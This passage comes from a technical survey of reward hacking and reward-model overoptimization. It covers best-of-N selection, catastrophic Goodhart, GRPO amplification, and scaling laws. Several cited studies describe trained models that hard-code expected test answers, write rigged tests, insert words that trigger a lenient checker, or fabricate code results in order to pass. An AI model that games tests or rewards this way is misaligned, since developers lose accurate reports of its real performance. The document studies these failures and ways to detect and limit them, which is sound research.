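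Gui and colleagues prove the general version for bounded quality and errors independent of quality. Under Gaussian errors, best-of-N keeps improving toward the best quality the policy can produce. Under Laplace errors, it levels off between the average and the best. Under heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average quality of a random output. In that case, if some moderate N does better than random choice, there is a best N, and searching far beyond it loses the gain. With independent errors, though, the eventual result is never worse than random choice.

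The best N can be small. In the half-correct example, Gui and colleagues calculate that it is 5 for a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these figures.

They also simulated the process for N up to 512, drawing 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination of error type and accuracy. With Gaussian errors, quality never fell. With very heavy-tailed errors (2.5 degrees of freedom), it fell at every level of accuracy. Raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from N = 12 to N = 32 and cut the subsequent loss from about 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. A more accurate reward model with the same kind of errors therefore delays and reduces the fall but doesn't prevent it.

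### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning has a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard can fail completely. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit.

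The proof constructs such a policy by raising the combined probability of all outputs that score above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$. Each of these outputs scores more than $t$, so the change adds about $c$ to the average score. Suppose the reference policy exceeds any large score $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and $c=10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy produces these outputs once in a hundred draws instead of once in a billion, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the average score rises by about the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is not a heavy tail, the divergence would stay near 10 nats however high the threshold.

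Almost everything this policy produces is what the reference policy would have produced. Unless true quality is also heavy-tailed, the policy's average true quality approaches the reference policy's, while its average score can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that such policies exist, but note that training may well not produce one. By contrast, they prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

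Bounding the reward model's scores would prevent catastrophic Goodhart in training, though it can distort the goal when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as with financial returns. It wouldn't change which output best-of-N picks, because squashing the scores preserves their order.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. One was a small model built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and the other was the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. If a policy gave the best of these strings as 1% of its outputs, its average score would rise by about 0.02, a very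 small gain for the roughly 13 nats of KL divergence it would incur.

This is only partly reassuring, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed too. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause overoptimization, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

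### Errors that are largest on bad outputs

Dependence can do more damage than heavy tails. It can do so even when the errors are Gaussian, if the scores of wrong outputs vary more than those of correct ones. If correct outputs score 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, wrong outputs score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, and half of all outputs are correct, then a correct output outscores a wrong one 80% of the time, which would be a respectable test result. Yet while 78% of the outputs that score 3 are correct, only 15% of those that score 6 are.

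| N | Best-of-N is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 90 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 27% |

The density of a normal distribution far from its mean depends more on its spread than on its mean. The leading term of the log density at score $s$ is $-s^2/2\sigma^2$, which depends only on the spread $\sigma$, while the mean enters through a term that grows only in proportion to $s$. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N therefore converges on whichever quality level has the largest scoring errors. If that level is worse than average, a large enough N produces worse outputs than random choice. This happened by N = 512 in one of their simulations. In another, best-of-N output quality declined even though the scores ranked 83% of output pairs correctly.

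For two Gaussians like these, Yano and colleagues give a formula for roughly when the best wrong output catches up with the best correct one. With averages $\mu_c,\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c,\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong outputs,

$$N^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

In the example above, $N^\star$ is 90. The table shows that accuracy peaks near N = 10 and has already slipped by N = 90. Yano and colleagues describe the formula as a rough crossover point, not the exact optimum, so it's better as a warning sign than as a setting for N.

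They also checked whether real scores look like this. They had reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. So the conditions for an eventual decline seem to be common, though the decline may not begin at an N that anyone would use.

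### How often it happens with real reward models

Gui and colleagues' largest test used public data from four 2024 language models, with 32 outputs for each of about 500 prompts per task. The five tasks, all with answers a program could check, covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, instruction-following and Python programming. Pairing each task with each of 13 learned reward models gave 65 combinations.

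For each pairing, the *tail excess* is the share of correct outputs among the four highest-scoring of the 32 minus the share among all 32. A negative value means that the four highest-scoring outputs are correct less often than outputs drawn at random from the 32. Six of the 65 pairings had a negative tail excess, all on the programming task MBPP+. In the table, a rank accuracy of 50% means that the scores order correct and wrong programs no better than chance.

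| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best N | Loss in correctness from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B are uncertain, because the benefit of capping N for them was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The middle columns fit Yano and colleagues' rule for the second draw. Outputs improved with a second draw and then got worse with further draws for the two reward models that were slightly better than chance, while the second draw already made outputs worse for the four that were worse than chance.

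The six failures among the 65 pairings all came from the one programming task, where they involved six of the 13 reward models. These six could barely rank programs at all, so their weakness wasn't limited to the top scores. An ordinary ranking test would have exposed them, and Gui and colleagues confirm this. They chose a cap on N using half of each pairing's prompts and checked whether it helped on the other half. It clearly did in 9 of 130 trials. They then measured how well each statistic identified those nine in advance, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen harmless one. Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and plain rank accuracy 0.972, a difference not distinguishable from zero. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing.

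Compared with other wrong programs, the top-ranked ones were about 13% longer, more likely to parse without errors, and more likely to define the requested function and document it. They were less likely to include examples or assertions that would test the code. These are correlations, but they are consistent with reward models rewarding programs for looking finished.

Selecting outputs with the same reward model could also help with one policy and hurt with another. The eighth of programs that Eurus-7B scored highest was 13 points better than average when Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. The study had only 32 outputs per prompt, so it could not have detected a decline that begins at N = 100.

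In a second experiment, which went up to N = 256, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the answers to each problem in MATH-500, and four newer reward models scored them. When the reward models received both the question and the answer in the normal format, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline with any of them. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 points. This may suggest that a reward model gets hacked when it isn't given the question.

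That conclusion was wrong, or at least incomplete. In the answer-only condition, the researchers put the answer where the user's message normally goes, so they changed the format as well as removing the question. When they kept the normal format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the peak moved back to N = 96 and the subsequent drop was under 1 point, within sampling error. Even pairing answers with the wrong questions produced no clear decline. The unfamiliar format therefore explains at least part of the decline, and a developer could introduce the same fault by accident when connecting a reward model to a new system.

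### Remedies at selection time

The simplest remedy is to cap N. When quality is roughly Gaussian, this sacrifices little even with a perfect scorer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that the expected gain in this case grows no faster than $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 moves the selected output from about 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. In Gui and colleagues' data, capping N whenever the tail excess was negative raised held-out correctness by 9 points on the six bad pairings, compared with always using N = 32, but by less than 1 point on average across all 65 pairings.

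*HedgeTune*, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, chooses N from a one-time set of outputs with both proxy scores and trusted labels. It converts the scores to ranks and solves for the N at which a little more pressure neither helps nor hurts,

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0.$$

The left side is the derivative of $V(N)$. Since $V(N)$ can have several turning points, a solution might be a local minimum, so it is safer to compare the quality at each solution.

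HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that draws N outputs and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made true quality fall as the score rose within the top 5% of scores. From about N = 50, the tuned soft rule gave 10% more true quality than best-of-N. The same group also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on labels from a gold reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true quality rose and then fell as the search got harder, tuning found the setting with the highest true quality. Gui and colleagues compared a soft rule of this kind with their cap and could not tell which worked better. Both gained about 9 points on the six bad pairings.

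*Pessimistic selection* lowers each output's score by an allowance for how far it might be too high, then picks the output with the highest lowered score. *From Curiosity to Caution* derives bounds that favour this method over plain best-of-N in a Gaussian model. As with the shrinkage correction for the optimizer's curse, the method helps only if the allowance is larger where the reward model is wrong. Huang and colleagues' version, InferenceTimePessimism (2025), is designed so that extra draws don't make the result worse, according to Gui and colleagues, but it requires the probability that the reference policy assigns to each output.

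Other methods are designed to work without trusted labels. Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues (2026), estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. Yano and colleagues object that a heavy tail is harmless if the outputs in it are correct. Score spread had a poor AUC in Gui and colleagues' data, which is consistent with this objection, although they lacked the inputs to test Best-of-Tails itself.

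Yano and colleagues' method fits two bell curves to the scores drawn so far, assumes the correct outputs belong to the one with the higher average, and stops once N passes the estimated $N^\star$. With a reward model that was especially prone to hacking, it improved accuracy on the problems where best-of-N declined and also saved computation. But if a blind spot produces a cluster of wrong outputs with high scores, the method will treat that cluster as correct. Yano and colleagues acknowledge this risk and consider it rare in practice. A developer can check for it by labelling a few outputs from each cluster. Those outputs should come from the policy that will be in use, because Eurus-7B's results reversed between two policies.

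## How training finds and reinforces accepted errors

### The training loop

Best-of-N can only select from outputs the policy already generates, and the policy doesn't change from one prompt to the next. If an accepted error appears once in 100,000 outputs, 16 draws will almost never include it, even after many prompts. In training, by contrast, each update changes the policy that generates the next batch.

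In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the policy writes several outputs for each prompt and the verifier scores them. The training program computes each output's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the output's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

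If one program in a group of four passes its tests, its advantage is 1.73, and each failing program has an advantage of −0.58. The update is the same whether the passing program solves the problem or hard-codes the test answers. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy update. A single pass in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, so GRPO reinforces a pass most strongly on problems where passes are rare. Those are also the problems where the mathematicians in Rao and colleagues' study most often judged the passes to be wrong.

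Small gains compound over rounds of training. If each round multiplies the odds of that one-in-100,000 error by 1.5, the error makes up only about one output in 1,700 after 10 rounds, but 3% of outputs after 20 and more than half after 29. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *optimization amplification* for the way training pushes a policy into a reward model's blind spots.

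### What makes the hacked share grow

The multiplier in that example was an assumption. Every output that passes earns the same reward, so an accepted error becomes more common relative to correct outputs only if the updates favour it for some other reason.

Moya and colleagues work out when this happens for a pass/fail verifier. They divide outputs into correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs, with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. The acceptance rate is $p=p_G+p_H$, which is also the average reward, and the hacked share is $q=p_H/p$. They track the log-odds $z=\ln(p_H/p_G)$, which rise exactly when the hacked share rises.

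For each group of outputs, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of that group's probability. It is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make the group more probable. If training moves the parameters continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\dot z=p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}}+\underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

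The hacked share grows when the bracket is positive. The factor in front of the bracket slows any change in the share when the verifier accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing.

*Hack bias* is the effect of how common accepted errors already are. They contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passes, so the larger that share, the more of the update goes into reinforcing them. This term is never negative.

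This is easiest to see in a policy with one output of each kind. Each output has its own adjustable number, and the outputs affect each other only because their probabilities must add up to one. The leakage term is then always −1 and the hack bias is $2q$. If 30% of passes are errors, the bracket is −0.4 and the hacked share shrinks. If 60% are errors, the bracket is 0.2 and the share grows. For this policy, the hacked share grows exactly when the accepted error is already more common than the correct output.

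*Correctness-to-hack leakage* is the effect of shared features. It is positive when the change that makes correct outputs more likely relative to rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely relative to correct ones. We can build a simple example from Arunkumar and colleagues' flawed verifier, which never penalized an explanation for citing irrelevant features. Suppose explanations that cite too few features are rejected, those that cite the right number are correct, and padded ones are accepted errors. Suppose also that training can adjust only one parameter, $\theta$, which controls how much the policy cites. Raising $\theta$ by one unit multiplies both the odds of a correct explanation against a short one and the odds of a padded explanation against a correct one by $e$. Here the leakage is +1 and the hack bias is $q$, so the hacked share grows even when it starts near zero.

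| Dial setting $\theta$ | Rejected | Correct | Accepted errors | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 77.6% | 11.7% | 0.893 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 46.9% | 52.2% | 0.991 |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 10.8% | 89.1% | over 0.999 |

Between the last two rows the average reward rises by less than 0.01 while correctness drops by 36 points. A developer watching the reward would think that training had finished. (Movement along the dial slows as rejections run out, so a real run might stop before the last row.)

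### When reward rises and correctness falls

A growing hacked share doesn't have to mean fewer correct outputs, because the policy may be turning rejected outputs into correct ones at the same time. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls when

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as the accepted outputs shift toward errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more outputs.

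For the earlier policy with three separate outputs, if two-thirds of its passes are errors, correctness can rise or fall depending on the acceptance rate. At 60% acceptance, correctness rises because it gains 0.030 per unit of training time from rising acceptance and loses 0.011 from the shift toward errors. At 90%, it falls because the gain is 0.004 and the loss is 0.006. The gain is smaller at 90% because few rejected outputs are left to improve.

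Moya and colleagues simulated simple choice tasks, varying the initial share of errors among accepted responses. When that share started at 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and accepted errors. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% of outputs were correct. In the three-output policy, an even split between correct answers and accepted errors would have stayed even. The language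 model may have shifted toward copying because the same habit works on every prompt, while answering correctly requires applying the rules.

The equations assume that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct output, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. If the verifier rejects some correct outputs, the analysis of the hacked share still applies among accepted outputs, but total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer. The equations also describe only the current policy. Each update changes the vectors $s$ as well as the probabilities, so a hacked share that is growing now could shrink later. The digit experiment used ordinary GRPO updates and its results were consistent with the theory, but it used a small model and a planted exploit.

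### Which scoring errors do harm

With graded scores, a wrong score can matter a great deal or not at all. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on training. Their starting point is the rate at which training raises an output's *logit*, the number that the policy converts into a probability. For a policy whose outputs share no features, the rate for output $y$ is

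$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its proxy score and $V$ is the policy's average proxy score. An output gains from its own score only if that score is above average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

Some errors are therefore *benign*. If a reward model gives a terrible answer −0.5 instead of the correct −1, and the policy's average reward is 0, training still makes the answer rarer.

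The *harmful* errors include the familiar case of a bad output that outscores the best one. A bad output with a middling score can also do harm if that score is above average and the policy produces the bad output more often than the best one. Training then moves the policy toward the bad output, and the policy may stay there for a long time.

The same mechanism makes some errors beneficial. In Shang and colleagues' example, the correct score is 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all the others. If the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%, accurate scores average −0.62. The mediocre output's logit then rises at a rate of 0.284, about 17 times as fast as the best output's, which rises at 0.016. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, only the best output has an above-average score, and training moves the policy directly toward it.

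Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved by using the mistaken score has no upper limit as the best output's starting probability, $\epsilon$, approaches zero. Training with accurate scores takes a time of at least the order of $\epsilon^{-14/13}$, while training with the mistaken score takes at most the order of $\epsilon^{-1}$. Ignoring constants, the proven speedup is only a factor of about three when $\epsilon$ is one in a million.

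They found a similar effect in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two extra instructions at once, such as starting a response with a verb. When the model could already follow one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught it only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. In some other cases, though, half credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

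Errors on very rare outputs are not always benign. Shang and colleagues prove that they have little effect if the outputs' starting probability is below a threshold, but that threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training. When the longest feature vector has length one, it shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of training time. This is a worst-case bound, and errors in real policies may stay benign at much higher starting probabilities. Still, for any given starting probability, the guarantee stops applying if training continues long enough. In the dial example, an error that began at 1% of outputs ended up at 89%.

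Accounting for these distinctions improves the usual test of a reward model only a little. Shang and colleagues devised a version of ranking accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse outputs score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a gold reward model. The new measure usually correlated with the improvement better than plain ranking accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

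### Random and systematic mistakes

When Hou randomly flipped 10% of verdicts, best-of-32 got worse but reinforcement learning did not measurably suffer, because training averages over many verdicts, while a single wrong verdict can mislead best-of-N. With those flips, a correct output receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so learning is slower.

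A *systematic* error depends on what the output contains, so the policy can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two language models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, using an exact checker into which they had inserted particular mistakes. Without the inserted mistakes, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

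| Mistake added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops at a lower level |
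| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The models avoided these mistaken rejections by changing their style. When the checker rejected English, the smaller model learned to answer in Chinese, while the larger one inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify the text.

"Certainly" and "python" are equally irrelevant to arithmetic but had very different effects. With "Certainly", the model opened its answer with the word and then did mostly correct working. Once every answer in a group passed, all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With "python", the model began writing code it couldn't run and made up the result, and the reward reinforced this whole habit along with the word. For the sum above, the model gave −033.054, when the answer is 79.637.

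Egashira and colleagues measured this with *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing a trigger would have if an exact checker scored them. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rarer phrases faded if it was negative, but spread along with the correct behaviour if it was positive. This roughly matches the two terms in Moya and colleagues' equation, with frequency corresponding to hack bias and conditional advantage to leakage. But even the rarer phrases appeared in around 5% of outputs at the start, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to exploits that initially appear in one in a million outputs.

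The checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. A checker that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one led to a plateau. When the researchers changed it to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the results were worse, especially for the larger model. This was probably because the remaining mistakes all pushed the model's answers in the same direction.

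### Different methods reach different blind spots

Training, selection and prompting can exploit different weaknesses in the same reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this using two alternative proxies and a policy with only five possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
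| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e, and Proxy B overrates a, the most common output. Wahi models training as the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, with $\beta$ lowered to 0.05. He models prompting as a single parameter that shifts probability toward a or toward e, within a fixed limit. The table below gives the average true reward at each method's strongest setting.

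| Method | Under Proxy A | Under Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Training stand-in | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting stand-in | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under Proxy A, training and best-of-N peak at about 0.67 and 0.68 with moderate pressure, then get worse. Best-of-4,096 returns e almost every time because e has the highest score. The trained policy produces d 47% of the time and e 33% of the time, because the KL penalty favours the output that was more common at the start. Output e would overtake d only if $\beta$ fell below about 0.041. A developer who used best-of-N to search for blind spots would find e but could miss d, the bad output that this trained policy produces most.

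The prompting stand-in can't concentrate on e, so it does best under Proxy A. This limit doesn't help under Proxy B, where the overrated output is already the most common one and even a small shift can do damage.

The numbers depend on how Wahi set up each stand-in, so they don't rank the methods in general. He also cites a real case of prompting going wrong, from his earlier work on a production system. An automatic prompt revision copied the vocabulary that a language-model judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for how well the system explained its decisions rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

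### Measuring the concentration

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how much training concentrates failures where scores rise. Their models had to answer a question about an image, or refuse if answering would be unsafe. The simplest reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

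They define the *reward hacking rate* (RHR) as the share of all the trained model's outputs that a judge classifies as hacking. The *newly rewarded failure rate* (NRFR) is the same share, but only for prompts where the trained model's output has a higher proxy score than the starting model's. The judge was a 235-billion-parameter language model from the same family as the trained models, so its verdicts may differ from people's.

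For a model with 2 billion parameters, RHR was 42.6% with the simplest reward and 25.5% with the keyword reward. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figures were 18.3% and 11.9%. On clearly safe or clearly risky questions, NRFR was higher than RHR for both models and both rewards. Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively created failures.

The comparison of the two rates can't establish that by itself, because selecting prompts where the score rose also selects overestimates. Suppose training changed nothing, and 20% of outputs are accepted errors, 30% are correct and pass, and 50% fail. If one output is drawn as the "before" and another as the "after", the score rises only when the first fails and the second passes, and 40% of those passes are accepted errors. NRFR would then be 40% and RHR 20% with no training effect. To rule this out, researchers could compute NRFR for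 two sets of outputs from the starting model and check how much higher NRFR is after training.

Yao and colleagues' direct comparisons of quality are better evidence. With the simplest reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's proxy score rose during training, but the judge rated its outputs an average of 0.98 points lower than the starting model's on a 0-to-10 scale. Even at 32 billion parameters, the judge preferred the starting model's output in 54.9% of cases. With the keyword reward, average quality improved at every size, but 26.4% of the largest model's outputs were still worse than before training.

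### When hacking takes over

One might hope to predict trouble by counting accepted errors before training starts. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that this isn't enough. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In one set of problems, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, so a model could write its own easy version and pass. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the outputs exploit the loophole. (They count a working program as a hack if it comes with a rigged test, so not every hack is an accepted error.)

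A model that hacked more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. The timing of onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe and changed when the researchers altered the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of outputs per problem.

Sampling more outputs per problem could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a larger group being more likely to contain a rare hack for training to reinforce. GRPO's scaling may add to this effect. When an output is so rare that it is the only pass in its group, the average push it receives grows roughly with $\sqrt{G-1}$, where $G$ is the group size, so going from 16 outputs to 64 about doubles the push.

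Starting with easy problems also made reward hacking start earlier than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks.

Their simulator, SimHack, predicts onset for a training recipe without running it. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else, and it learns from a few past runs how reinforcing an output on one problem changes the probabilities on others. They fitted it to 10 runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight new recipes with the larger model. The typical error was 11.3%. Estimating the median from five real runs of each recipe gave an error of 23.5%, largely because runs of the same recipe differ so much. SimHack needs past runs on the same pool of problems and a detector for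 the hack, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has thought to look for.

The researchers also used SimHack to choose four problem orderings. In real training, these delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. The standard orderings included the easy-first one, so the improvement over a sensible default may be smaller.

In another set of problems, the prompt showed some example tests, and programs that passed only those tests still earned full reward. At first, most of these programs were ordinary wrong attempts that happened to pass. Far fewer hard-coded the expected answers, like one that returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid, but hard-coding eventually dominated training. The ordinary attempts were wrong in unrelated ways, so reinforcing one probably did little to make the others more likely. Hard-coding works on any problem with visible tests, so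 reinforcing it on one problem can make it more likely on all of them.

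## How the gap grows with optimization pressure

Even without a detector for a particular exploit, researchers can see how the gap between proxy score and true quality grows by measuring the average of each at several levels of optimization pressure. Most researchers measure pressure by the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

### Best-of-N in nats

For best-of-N, the divergence follows from the density of the winner's score rank, $Nu^{N-1}$. A random output is equally likely to have any rank, so this density is also the factor by which selection makes outputs at rank $u$ more probable. Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

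$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the original policy is 1.8 nats at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. Once N is large, each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

The calculation assumes that the same output is never drawn twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a policy writes only two possible summaries, each half the time, best-of-16 almost always returns the higher-scoring one. The true divergence is then 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.8. The formula overshoots by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the policy's most likely output. It is therefore accurate for long answers if N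 isn't too large, because any exact wording is very improbable. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 draws.

In another example, a policy has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one appears about once in 10,000 draws, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence rises to about 1.4 nats and stays near there while N, the number of draws, is in the tens or low hundreds. It then climbs toward 9.2 nats as the rare output starts to appear. A developer who saw the divergence level off might think more draws would change nothing, which would be a serious mistake if the rare output scored highest because of a blind spot in the reward model.

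### The founding experiment

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the experiment that most later work builds on, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

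The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Each method has its own $\alpha$, which governs the early gain, and its own $\beta$, which governs the later loss. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

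Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives the distance $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and its height is $\beta$ times that distance. The table uses made-up coefficients, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-N and $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.3$ for reinforcement learning.

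| KL divergence (nats) | Draws needed for best-of-N | Gold gain, best-of-N | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.14 |

Best-of-N performance peaks at a KL of 4 nats and is back to its starting level by 16, while reinforcement learning peaks at about 14. In the real curves, reinforcement learning also needed more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to degrade it.

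The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to $d$, though Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted it well. If it grows as $1.2d$ in the best-of-N example, the gap between proxy and gold is $0.2d+0.25d^2$. When the gold score peaks, it has risen by 1.0 and the proxy score by 2.4. More than half of the apparent gain is therefore false before true quality starts to fall, so a developer who waits for outputs to get worse will see the problem late.

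Gao and colleagues attribute the part of the gap that grows in proportion to $d$ to regressional Goodhart, and most of the $\beta$ term to extremal Goodhart. They infer this from the shape of the curves, but other causes could produce a similar shape.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small drop in $\beta$ has a large effect because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 14 to 37 nats and raises its height from 1.14 to 1.51.

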